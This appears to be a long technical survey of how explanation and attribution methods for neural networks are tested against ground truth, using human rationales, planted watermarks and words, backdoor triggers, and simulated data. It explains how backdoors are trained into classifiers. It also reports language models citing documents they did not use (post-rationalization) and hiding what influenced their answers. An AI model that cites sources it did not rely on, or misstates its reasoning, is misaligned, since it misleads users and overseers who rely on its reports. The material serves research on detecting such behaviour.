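Suppose a review reads "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb and the ending is genuinely moving". An annotator marks six words in two spans, "the acting is superb" and "genuinely moving", as reasons for a positive label. An attribution method's top four words are "thin", "superb", "genuinely" and "moving". The annotator marked three of these four, so precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/6. Token F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.6.

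ERASER's other overlap score compares whole spans. It uses intersection over union (IOU), a measure from computer vision that is also used for image regions. IOU divides the number of tokens two spans share by the number that appear in either. A selected span counts as a match if its IOU with some marked span exceeds 0.5. The selected span "genuinely moving" matches a marked span exactly, but "superb" has an IOU of only 1/4 with the marked span "the acting is superb", so it gets no credit, even though it is the word that expresses the praise. One of the three selected spans and one of the two marked spans match, which gives an F1 of 0.4.

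For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues also used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). It summarizes precision and recall of the marked tokens across all cutoffs in the ranking, so evaluators do not have to choose k.

The word "thin" lowers both F1 scores because the annotator, whose task was to mark support for the label, left it out. But a good classifier may well use the word as evidence against a positive label, and a method that ranks words by attribution magnitude would then correctly select it.

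### What the ERASER results showed

The models in ERASER, which used the language model BERT and older word representations, are now outdated. The comparison of methods is still useful because attention, gradients and LIME all explained the same trained model on each data set. The table lists each method's AUPRC and its comprehensiveness, which is the average drop in the predicted probability when the top-ranked words are removed.

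| Method | Movie Reviews: AUPRC | Movie Reviews: drop | MultiRC: AUPRC | MultiRC: drop | e-SNLI: AUPRC | e-SNLI: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.208 | 0.213 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

Attention agreed best with the annotators on five of the seven data sets, but removing LIME's top words reduced the model's confidence more on all seven. On Movie Reviews and MultiRC, the two measures rank the three methods in opposite orders. Removal is an imperfect test of faithfulness, but choosing the method that agreed best with annotators on those two data sets would have meant choosing the one whose top words mattered least to the model. Comparing the methods with random scores is also useful,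 because random scores reached an AUPRC of 0.594 on CoS-E, higher than the gradient or LIME.

DeYoung and colleagues also tested Lei and colleagues' rationalizer, which selects words from the input and classifies using only those words. On e-SNLI, a version trained to imitate the human marks had a token F1 of 0.69 against them and a classification score of 0.92. A version that never saw the marks had a token F1 of 0.38 and a classification score of 0.90. The second version classified almost as well using a rather different selection of words, although its choice of words may have conveyed some of the answer.

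### Why agreement supports plausibility only

If the X-ray network relies on the timestamp, a correct saliency map has a precision of 0 against a radiologist's marks. A map that highlighted the tumor would score higher, even though it would fail to show the network's reliance on the timestamp.

If LIME and gradients match the marks far better than chance, that is weak evidence that they identify the words the model relied on. They have no access to the marks, which suggests that the information came from the model. But a network can represent which words carry sentiment without basing a given prediction on them, and a method can find the marked words because they are unusual or prominent. Attention weights also come from the model, and in ERASER they matched the marks well while having comparatively little effect on the predictions.

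The marks may not even record how annotators reached their own judgments. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) points to psychological experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched. In some annotation projects, annotators receive the correct label and look for support for it, so they do not decide anything themselves.

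Human marks remain useful to anyone who wants a model to use particular evidence, because they set a standard for the model's behavior and developers can train on them. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) reports that a text classifier trained to direct its attention to human-marked passages produced explanations that people judged to support its decisions better than an ordinary classifier's explanations did. This result again concerns plausibility rather than faithfulness, but a developer may want both.

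Annotators' marks can also help check a finished model. Shanklin and colleagues describe a clinician who uses an explanation to see whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. This check works only if the clinician already has reason to trust the attribution method, because otherwise a mismatch with the marks could come from an error in the method rather than the model.

### Comparisons with current language models

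Language models can name the words behind their own answers, so recent studies compare three kinds of rationale: human, self-given and attribution-based. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to classify texts and then list the relevant words. They have since extended the study to newer models. On English film reviews, the models' lists mostly agreed with human marks at a κ of 0.4 to 0.6. On claims about climate change, κ was only 0.12 to 0.24, but the human annotators of those claims had agreed with one another at a κ of 0.36, so no model could have scored much higher.

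Brandl and Eberle then masked the selected words and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Masking the first few words of the self-given rationales lowered it at least as much as masking those of the human rationales, and more than masking the top words from LRP or input times gradient. However, the human and self-given rationales had an advantage in this comparison. Neither people nor models had ranked their words, so Brandl and Eberle ranked them by searching for the ones whose removal lowered the preference most. Masking the self-given words in random order had a weaker effect.

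The attribution methods often gave their highest scores to formatting, such as the hidden marker that opens a text, or to bylines and the names of news agencies. No annotator would mark these, but the model needs the opening marker for its internal processing and might be using a news agency's name as a shortcut. Scoring by agreement with human marks counts all such selections as errors, even those that correctly identify what the model used.

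Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested explanations without human annotations. They gave a second language model one answer from the model under study, with or without an explanation, and had it predict the first model's answer to another question about the same passage. Across three models, the step-by-step reasoning written before the answer increased exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. Naming the sentence with the highest attribution added 10 to 17 points, a justification written after the answer added 3 to 4, and naming the top word added almost nothing. Reasoning from Llama, one of the three models, improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by 18 points on average, so most of the benefit came from information about the passage rather than about Llama.

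### Citations that support an answer the model did not derive from them

Many language models use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), answering questions from retrieved documents and citing them. A citation resembles a rationale because it selects one part of the input as the basis of a statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also causally influenced the statement.

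A reader can check whether a citation is correct by opening the document, but can't tell from the output whether it is faithful. When asked for the capital of Germany, a model may take "Berlin" from a document and cite that document. It may also produce the same output by recalling the answer from training and then citing a document that happens to agree, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

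One test for post-rationalization used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters trained to give cited answers, on real users' questions and passages from Wikipedia. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor Penguin", added it to the end of a different document and ran the model again. The bare phrase adds no evidence, so a model that cites what it used should ignore it. The new answer repeated the phrase in 63 to 70 percent of cases. In those cases, the model cited the altered document 12 percent of the time if it was random, 57 percent if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent if the model had already cited it for something else.

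Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57 percent of citations lacking faithfulness, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. The figure measures how often the model cites documents that have had words pasted into them, so it is weak evidence of how many citations in unaltered documents are unfaithful. The 55 percent is especially hard to interpret without knowing how often the model would have cited those documents anyway.

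Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, supplied that control in a reproduction with a 7-billion-parameter model. On questions from the same source, planting four words in a relevant but uncited passage drew the citation to it in 14.0 percent of cases, compared with none when no words were planted. The rate was only 2.9 percent on a data set of web pages. For passages that the model had already cited elsewhere, the citation rate, loosely counted as any citation, fell from 100 percent before planting to between 79 and 90 percent after. The model, the choice of phrase and the scoring all differed from the original, so the gap between 57 and 14 percent has no single explanation.

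In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary. The second citation is clearly poor, but the model could have taken Ledger's name from the article both times. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that a model told to answer from the passages may be following that instruction when it cites a passage to which they have added words from the answer.

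*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) uses a more direct test, replacing a value in the answer, typically a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages. A model that still gives the original date instead of the false one has relied on memory rather than the passages. Among 417 to 498 clear cases per model, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2 percent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3 percent for the largest tested, and was 15.7 percent for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The share depends on how implausible the false date is. For the largest Qwen model, it was 8.5 percent when the date was wrong by two to five years and 17.6 percent when it was wrong by more than a century. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100 percent of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

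Developers usually check citations with a second model that judges whether a passage supports a statement. Abbas and colleagues found that such a checker did no better than chance at telling answers from memory apart from answers that came from the passages. They attribute this to the way models choose citations, but the altered passages contradicted the dates the answering model remembered, so a perfect checker would have caught the answers from memory. With unaltered passages, a correct answer from memory usually agrees with the cited document, so even a perfect checker could not detect that the answering model never used the document.

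## Natural data altered so that the model must use a planted feature

An evaluator can be sure that a model used a feature if the model could not have been so accurate without that feature. Researchers create this situation by adding a feature, such as a watermark, to real images or texts and changing the labels so that only the added feature predicts them. They then train a network on the altered data, confirm that it is accurate, and check whether attribution methods identify the planted feature.

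Planting a feature that predicts the label does not guarantee that a network will use it. If every X-ray showing cancer carried a watermark, a network could still reach high accuracy by finding the tumors instead. Zhou and colleagues therefore begin by making the original content less useful for predicting the label.

### Making the planted feature necessary

In label reassignment with two classes, each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise receives the other label. If r is 0.8, a network that correctly recognizes every original class will match 80 percent of the new labels on average. It can also reach 80 percent when r is 0.2, by always giving the opposite answer. Without a planted feature, expected accuracy is therefore at most max(r, 1 − r). This ceiling is lowest at r = 0.5, where the original content carries no information about the new label. With more than two classes,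 the experimenter chooses the probability of changing each label to each other label, and the ceiling is the largest of these probabilities.

The next step is input manipulation, which plants a feature according to the new label. For example, the experimenter might put a watermark on every positive image and none of the negative ones. The watermark now predicts the label perfectly, so a network can reach 100 percent accuracy, but it can exceed the ceiling only by using the watermark.

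The ground truth has to include places where a watermark could appear but doesn't. Suppose positive images have a watermark on the top edge and negative images have one on the bottom edge. A network could classify them using only the top edge, predicting "negative" when there is no watermark there. For a negative image, a correct attribution would then highlight the empty top edge, and an evaluator who accepted only the bottom edge would count this as an error. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by using the joint effective region, which contains all input positions that any of the manipulations could alter, in this case both edges.

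A network could also exceed the ceiling by luck, because a test set is finite. For N test images and a ceiling of p*, the probability that a network ignoring the planted feature reaches an accuracy of p or higher is at most

Σ C(N, n) · (p*)ⁿ · (1 − p*)^(N − n), summed from n = ⌊pN⌋ to N

Zhou and colleagues used 200 test images for each pair of classes. With r = 0.5, a network that ignores the planted feature has a probability of at most about 0.003 of getting at least 120 right (60 percent), and at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of getting at least 190 right (95 percent). The guarantee weakens as r rises. With r = 0.9, the probability of reaching 95 percent is at most about 0.008. With r = 1, such a network could reach 100 percent, so high accuracy doesn't show that a network uses the planted feature.

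### Results on bird images

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and paired species that are easy to confuse. They planted five kinds of artifact: blur around the edges, a darker center, a stripe of shifted color, a stripe of random noise, and a small watermark resembling a camera's file name. They then trained 100 copies of ResNet-34, a standard image network, with r = 0.5 and the artifact in positive images only. Seventy of them exceeded 95 percent accuracy.

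For these networks, almost all attribution should fall on the joint effective region. None of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP, here a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values) consistently came close. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 percent of its attribution on the region when the region covered 40 percent of the image. A uniform map would have put 40 percent there.

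The methods were often better at locating a watermark that was present than at marking the area where one was missing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks try to detect the watermark and output "negative" by default if they don't find it. LIME tests importance by hiding parts of an image, which can remove a watermark but can't add a missing one.

Expecting an attribution share of nearly 100 percent is slightly too strict. High accuracy shows which feature decides the class, but attributions explain the size of a score, which other features can also affect. Suppose a watermark raises a network's score by 10 and the shape of the bill raises it by up to 1. The watermark alone would decide the class, but a correct attribution could still give the bill 1/11 of the total. The share is also calculated from absolute values, so many small positive and negative attributions outside the region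 lower it even if they cancel out. It is therefore hard to say how much of SHAP's missing 31 percent is error.

Comparing attributions as a network's reliance changes avoids some of this difficulty. As accuracy rises above 50 percent during training, the network must be relying more on the artifact. Attribution to the region increased consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. The trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations of method and artifact. Making the artifacts more visible also helped consistently only for SHAP with watermarks.

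### The Shapley bound

When r is above 0.5, a network can use both the bird and the artifact, so there is no single correct share. Zhou and colleagues derive a lower limit by treating the image as two players in the sense of Shapley values, the manipulated region M and everything else, O. Let a(S) be the expected accuracy when only the features in S are available. Averaging over the two orders in which the players can arrive gives M the value

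v(M) = ½[a(M) − a(∅)] + ½[a(M ∪ O) − a(O)]

With no information, accuracy is 0.5. For a near-perfect classifier, a(M) and a(M ∪ O) are both about 1, because the artifact predicts every label. The original content alone can give an accuracy of at most r, so v(M) is at least ½(0.5) + ½(1 − r), or 0.75 − r/2. The two players together raise accuracy by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1, so the artifact's share of this gain is at least (0.75 − r/2)/0.5, or 1.5 − r. This minimum is 100 percent for r = 0.5, 70 percent for r = 0.8 and 50 percent for r = 1.

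They trained 120 networks with r between 0.5 and 1, all of which exceeded 95 percent accuracy. For watermarks, SHAP's attribution to the region fell as r rose, which the limit allows. The gradient followed the permitted range only on images that contained the watermark. The other artifacts showed no such pattern, even with SHAP, which is designed to approximate Shapley values.

A map that falls below this limit is not necessarily wrong, because the limit divides the accuracy over a whole data set between two groups, while a saliency map divides one image's score among pixels. Another problem is that a(M) measures how well the network's predictions match the labels of other images with the same artifact. At r = 1, a network that ignored the watermark and recognized every bird would still have an a(M) of 1, so the watermark would receive half the credit. The unused body mass index received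 credit for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a(M) is counterintuitive and do not defend it. At r = 1, it also conflicts with their requirement that methods not highlight features the network ignores.

### Planted articles in beer reviews

For text, Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned labels to 12,000 beer reviews. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network with attention reached over 97 percent accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6 percent of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9 percent share of the words.

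In this network, a layer before the attention step combines each word with its context. The representation of "beer" can therefore contain information about the article before it, which would explain how the network could use the articles while giving them little attention. This is a good reason not to treat attention weights as attributions to words.

They then planted misleading articles. In one version of the data, the articles in the first half of each review determined the label, while those in the second half were all "a" or all "the" at random. Over 11 training runs, the informative articles received an average of 15.9 percent of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. In one run the network attended almost exclusively to the informative articles, and anyone who had trained only that network would have reached the opposite conclusion about attention.

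Rationale models, which select words and classify from those words alone, did much better when all articles were informative. With one exception, their precision and recall were nearly as high as the number of selected words allowed. The exception tended to select the first few words of each review, but it still selected some articles.

When only half of each review had informative articles, the models still selected almost only articles, but they included uninformative ones and missed some informative ones. The problem was worse for Lei and colleagues' rationalizer than for a later version with an easier training method. Including uninformative articles is the more serious error, because a reader would conclude that articles anywhere in the review affect the prediction. Any one informative article is enough to determine the label, so missing some of them is not a serious error.

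### Could networks in earlier tests ignore the planted cue?

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, introduced the BAM benchmark, which pastes objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes. The benchmark combines each of ten kinds of object with each of ten kinds of scene, so the same 100,000 images can train one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. Attribution to the object should be higher for the first network. Removing the object reduced the first network's accuracy from 91.1 percent to 9.7 percent, about chance, and slightly raised the second's.

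In another part of BAM, networks classify scenes, and a dog appears in every image of some scene types. The dog is more useful for identifying the scene when fewer scene types include it, so Yang and Kim expect it to receive more attribution in those cases. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could always recognize the scene from the background and ignore the dog.

Yang and Kim's own figures make it possible to test this objection. They measured accuracy on bamboo forests, which always had a dog in training, with and without the dog:

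| Scene types with a dog, out of 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without the dog (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

When only the bamboo forest images contained a dog, removing it lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points, though the network still recognized 78 percent of the forests. The network therefore used the dog, even though the objection is right that the design does not guarantee this. The objection would be serious if BAM required all attribution to fall on the dog, but BAM only requires the dog to receive more attribution when it matters more.

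In the table, the drop in accuracy is 14 to 21 points when up to six scene types have a dog, and close to zero from seven onwards. The figures therefore support only a comparison between these two groups of networks, not a gradual decline in the dog's importance.

Zhou and colleagues also object that BAM's removal tests use out-of-distribution inputs, unlike the training images. The criticism is fair for the test that replaced scenes with gray. It applies less to removing the dog, because the network had seen many scenes without dogs, although it had never seen a bamboo forest without one.

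GradCAM did well on all of BAM's measures. The gradient was poor at distinguishing the object network from the scene network, but it and GradCAM were the least likely to give a pasted object more attribution than the scenery it covered. The best method therefore depends partly on which comparison the evaluator chooses.

The objection is stronger against *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020). They trained a network to tell birds from dogs on images where every bird had a sky background and every dog had a bamboo forest behind it. The network classified 97 percent of empty backgrounds correctly, and they took the background alone as the ground truth. But this accuracy shows only that the background is sufficient for classification. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found high accuracy on the background alone, on the animals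 alone and on both together, so attribution to the animal could be correct.

Adebayo and colleagues scored 15 methods by structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies under noise, scored 0.075 against a mask covering the whole background and 0.98, the highest of any method, against a mask weighted by attributions for the background without the animal. Because the second mask depends on attributions, a high score shows that adding the animal hardly changed the map, not that the map was right.

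### Checking that the cue changes the prediction

Two years later, the same group directly tested whether a network relied on the cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a stripe or a background blur in one class of images. They then took cue-free images that the network assigned to other classes, added the cue, and measured the share that switched to the cue's class. They treated a network as relying on the cue if more than 85 percent switched, and as ignoring it if fewer than 10 percent did.

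This check works without reassigning labels. It rules out networks that ignore the cue, but not networks that use the cue together with other features. The networks that ignore the cue also serve as a control, because an attribution method should not highlight the tag for them. The table gives the average similarity between each method's maps and a map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays: tag used | Hand X-rays: tag ignored | Knee X-rays: tag used | Knee X-rays: tag ignored | Dog breeds: tag used | Dog breeds: tag ignored |
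|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that passes only positive signals backwards, produced maps that resembled the tag whether or not the network used it. Without the control, it would look like an excellent detector. For dog breeds, the gradient's maps looked more like the tag when the network did not use it than when it did. All the methods performed poorly on the background blur, even when the evaluators knew to look for it.

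Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median rating of 3 out of 5, whether or not they had been warned about possible cues. People who saw no explanation gave a median of 4, so the maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifiers. In response to this study, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal cues that users don't know about.

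### Planted words in text classifiers

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted shortcuts made of artificial words in film reviews and online comments. They added altered copies of existing examples, so that about one example in six contained a shortcut. The shortcut alone determined each copy's label, which amounts to label reassignment with r = 0.5 among the altered examples. The networks still had to learn the original task for the other examples, and their accuracy on it fell by at most 0.6 points.

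The shortcut was either a single word, a word that determined the label only if another special word was present, or a pair of words whose order determined the label. Networks trained with the shortcuts classified at least 99.7 percent of new shortcut examples correctly. Networks trained only on the original data classified 50 percent of them correctly, so the rest of the text did not help predict the label.

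Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. The table shows the precision of top-k selection on short film-review sentences, with k equal to the number of shortcut words.

| Method | LSTM: single word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
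| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of the components | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Input times gradient | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder word as baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The first two rows use the same gradients but summarize them differently. These networks represent each word as a vector, so the gradient has many components per word, which must be combined into a single score. Taking the length of the gradient vector found nearly every shortcut word in BERT, while taking the mean of its components missed more than half of those words, probably because positive and negative components cancel out. So a study that reports that the gradient failed may have tested only a poor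 way of summarizing it.

The best method also depends on the network. Input times gradient found every single-word shortcut in the LSTM but only 29 percent of them in BERT. But each result comes from a single training run, and the attention experiments on beer reviews show how much runs can differ.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker trains into a network. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small square, to some training images and labels them all as one target class. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but assigns images with the trigger to the target class. If an evaluator adds only the trigger to an image and the prediction changes, the trigger must have caused the change.

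Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted triggers in 36 image classifiers and tested seven attribution methods. They drew a box around the most highlighted area and measured its overlap with the trigger (intersection over union). They also replaced the pixels in the box with those of the original image and checked whether the classifier then predicted the correct class. Only one method, which treats the network as a black box, could uncover the entire trigger.

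The overlap measure and the restoration test can disagree sharply. For one small trigger in the corner of the image, GradCAM's overlap was only 0.16, but replacing the contents of its box restored the correct class every time. A box that is much too large produces this result because it covers the trigger along with a lot of irrelevant background, which the restoration test, like recall, does not penalize.

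*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier backdoor tests did not ensure that the trigger alone caused the change. Its benchmark, BackX, uses both visible watermarks and nearly invisible triggers that differ between images. It restores the highest-scored pixels a few at a time and measures how far the target class's score falls and how far the correct class's score recovers. The second measure matters because a method might find pixels that lower the target class's score without finding the trigger. All nine methods were better at lowering the target class's score than at restoring the correct one.

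Gradient-based methods often did best on BackX, while methods related to Integrated Gradients were more consistent across data sets. Yang and colleagues first used the benchmark to choose settings for each family of methods. For example, gradients worked better with absolute values, and GradCAM worked better when explaining probabilities rather than raw class scores. The ranking therefore compares methods under favorable settings, which a user would not know without a similar test. It also leaves out LIME, occlusion and SHAP, so it does not test Lin and colleagues' finding in favor of a black-box method.

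### Planted and natural features

Planted features may be easier for attribution methods to detect than natural ones. A watermark has sharp edges and a fixed location, and at r = 0.5 nothing else in the image predicts the label. A prediction on natural data may depend on many weak features spread over the whole image, such as texture and lighting. The artificial words in Bastings and colleagues' test also had no other meaning, because they did not occur in the original data.

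Some planted features may instead be harder to detect. LIME divides an image into patches of similar pixels. A bird's wing might fit one of these patches, but a faint stripe that crosses many of them may not fit any. Blur and missing watermarks are also unusual targets for methods that score what is present at each pixel.

Attribution methods do not always do better on tests that seem easier. Yang and colleagues found that methods did not locate more visible triggers any better, and suggest that a network needs only small changes to its weights to learn an obvious trigger. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails a simple test will probably fail harder ones. In the BERT results above, however, input times gradient did better on the rule about a word in context than on the simpler rule about a single word.

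*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) likewise warns that results from such tests might not transfer to real problems. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before explaining a model, developers train versions of it that must use known features and try the planned attribution method on those. The architecture and most of the data stay the same, although the planted feature may still differ from whatever the real model uses. Zhou and colleagues also propose using generative models to plant more realistic features.

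### Planted evidence in prompts

Users of a large language model usually can't retrain it on reassigned labels, but they can plant evidence in its prompt. The model may still answer correctly from memory, as in the earlier citation tests, unless the answer is random. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) inserts a sentence containing a random six-digit number into a long text, asks the model for the number, and keeps only the cases it gets right. A guess would be right about once in a million attempts, so each correct answer shows that the model used the inserted sentence.

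*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) similarly hides a passphrase of five random characters in passages from old books. Both studies provide the ground truth needed to test attribution methods, although neither was designed for that purpose. The task is narrow, because copying a code is much simpler than weighing evidence.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) tests attribution methods on prompts with two segments, the second of which contains the evidence for the answer. Its score rewards attribution to the evidence and penalizes attribution to the first segment. But two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, marked which words count as evidence. At the level of words, the test therefore has the same weakness as human annotation, because the marks show what another model identified as necessary for the answer.

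Other studies plant hints and examine what the model writes about them. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) adds hints that point to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option C, and uses a judge to check whether the response acknowledges the hint. If a model answers correctly without the hint but answers C with it, the hint probably influenced the answer. An acknowledgment alone is weaker evidence, because a response can mention the professor even when the hint did not affect the answer.

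*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gives a model information pointing to an answer and requires it to end its response by listing what it relied on. Leaving out information that influenced the answer is an omission error, and listing information that had no influence is a false attribution. A model that always lists the information, never lists it or lists it at random scores 0.5, so a model can't score well by listing everything.

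Attribution to the prompt is harder to define when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) gives a model a list of examples, only one of which is informative, and checks whether attribution methods find it. In one list, each word has a number, and the model must give the number for a word that appears earlier in the list. If the model first writes out its reasoning, that text becomes part of the input for the final answer and can receive attribution. One method assigned over 80 percent of its attribution to the reasoning, but the share differed widely between methods. The planted example may still be the original source of the answer, but a method that scores only direct influence on the last step can miss it.

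## Simulated data with known relevant features

Unlike photographs with a planted watermark, fully simulated data gives researchers control over the whole input. They also write the rule that generates the labels, so they know for certain which features determine them. But a network trained on the data may use other features, because equally accurate networks can use different ones. Unless researchers set the weights by hand, they need evidence that the network learned the intended rule before they can use the data to judge explanations of the network.

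### Four small tasks

*Learning to Explain* (2018), the paper that introduced L2X, used four small tasks that later studies have often reused. An input consists of about ten numbers drawn from normal distributions, and its label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + g(x)). *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (2022) gives the formulas:

- XOR: g(x) = exp(x₁x₂). Label 1 is more likely when x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs.
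- Orange skin: g(x) = exp(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² − 4). Label 1 is more likely within a distance of 2 from the origin, and the other class surrounds it like a peel.
- Nonlinear additive: g(x) = exp(−100 sin(2x₁) + 2|x₂| + x₃ + exp(−x₄)).
- Switch: x₁ comes from a normal distribution centered on either 3 or −3. In the first case, x₂ to x₅ determine the label by the orange skin rule. In the second, x₆ to x₉ determine it by the additive rule.

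Only the switch task needs a separate explanation for each input, because its relevant features vary from input to input. L2X did best on the switch and additive tasks. It tied with DeepLIFT and SHAP on XOR, and every method was nearly perfect on orange skin.

The additive task has a weakness as a test of explanations. The term 100 sin(2x₁) is usually far larger than the other three combined, so x₁ alone practically determines the label for more than 90 percent of inputs. A network could ignore x₂, x₃ and x₄ and lose little accuracy, but the ground truth counts all four features as relevant.

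Accuracy is also hard to interpret in these tasks because the labels are partly random. In XOR, an input with x₁ = x₂ = 1 has label 1 with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27 percent, so a network that had learned the rule perfectly would still often be wrong. To tell whether a network has learned the rule, a researcher would have to compare its accuracy with the rule's.

Later versions of the switch task use an eleventh feature as the switch. *Hide&Seek* (2026) measured how often each method identified the switch as important when the features were independent. Two newer selectors, REAL-x and Hide&Seek, identified it almost every time, compared with 81 percent for SHAP, 58 percent for L2X, 55 percent for INVASE and 18 percent for LIME. Each figure is an average over three tasks, with one run per task, and can be unstable. INVASE's rate, for example, dropped to 6 percent when the features were slightly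 correlated, then rose to 72 percent when the correlation was a little stronger.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) likewise found that L2X selected the switch for only 24, 31 and 62 percent of inputs in three such tasks. A selector can omit the switch because its choice of features from one branch already reveals which branch applies.

### Questions about rendered scenes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated images of three to ten objects on a gray surface. The objects vary in shape, color, size and material, and often partly hide one another. Each image comes with questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?"

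Each question is also written as a small program, which in this case finds the tiny cyan sphere and returns its material. Running the program on a description of the scene gives the answer and the objects needed to reach it. To locate those objects in the image, Arras and colleagues rendered each scene a second time with the lights off and every object in its own flat color. The pixels of the relevant objects form the ground-truth mask.

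The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, and 100,000 complex ones. It is less clear which objects are relevant to the complex questions. For example, one question identifies a small brown sphere and then asks about other objects of the same size. The narrowest mask contains only the sphere, a wider one adds the three other small objects, and the widest also includes a large shiny cylinder that the program processes in an intermediate step. Arras and colleagues report results for all three masks.

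Two metrics compare an attribution with the ground-truth mask. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of total attribution that falls inside the mask, computed after making all scores positive. Relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the K highest-scored pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. Precision and recall are equal at this cutoff, so a perfect ranking always scores 1.

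The network under study compares pairs of image positions, taking the question into account. It correctly answered 98.2 percent of the simple questions and 93.3 percent of the complex ones. The table gives average scores for correctly answered questions, excluding counting questions from the complex set.

| Method | Simple: mass on target | Simple: rank accuracy on target | Simple: mass on all objects | Complex: mass on narrowest mask |
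|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Input times gradient | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| GradCAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

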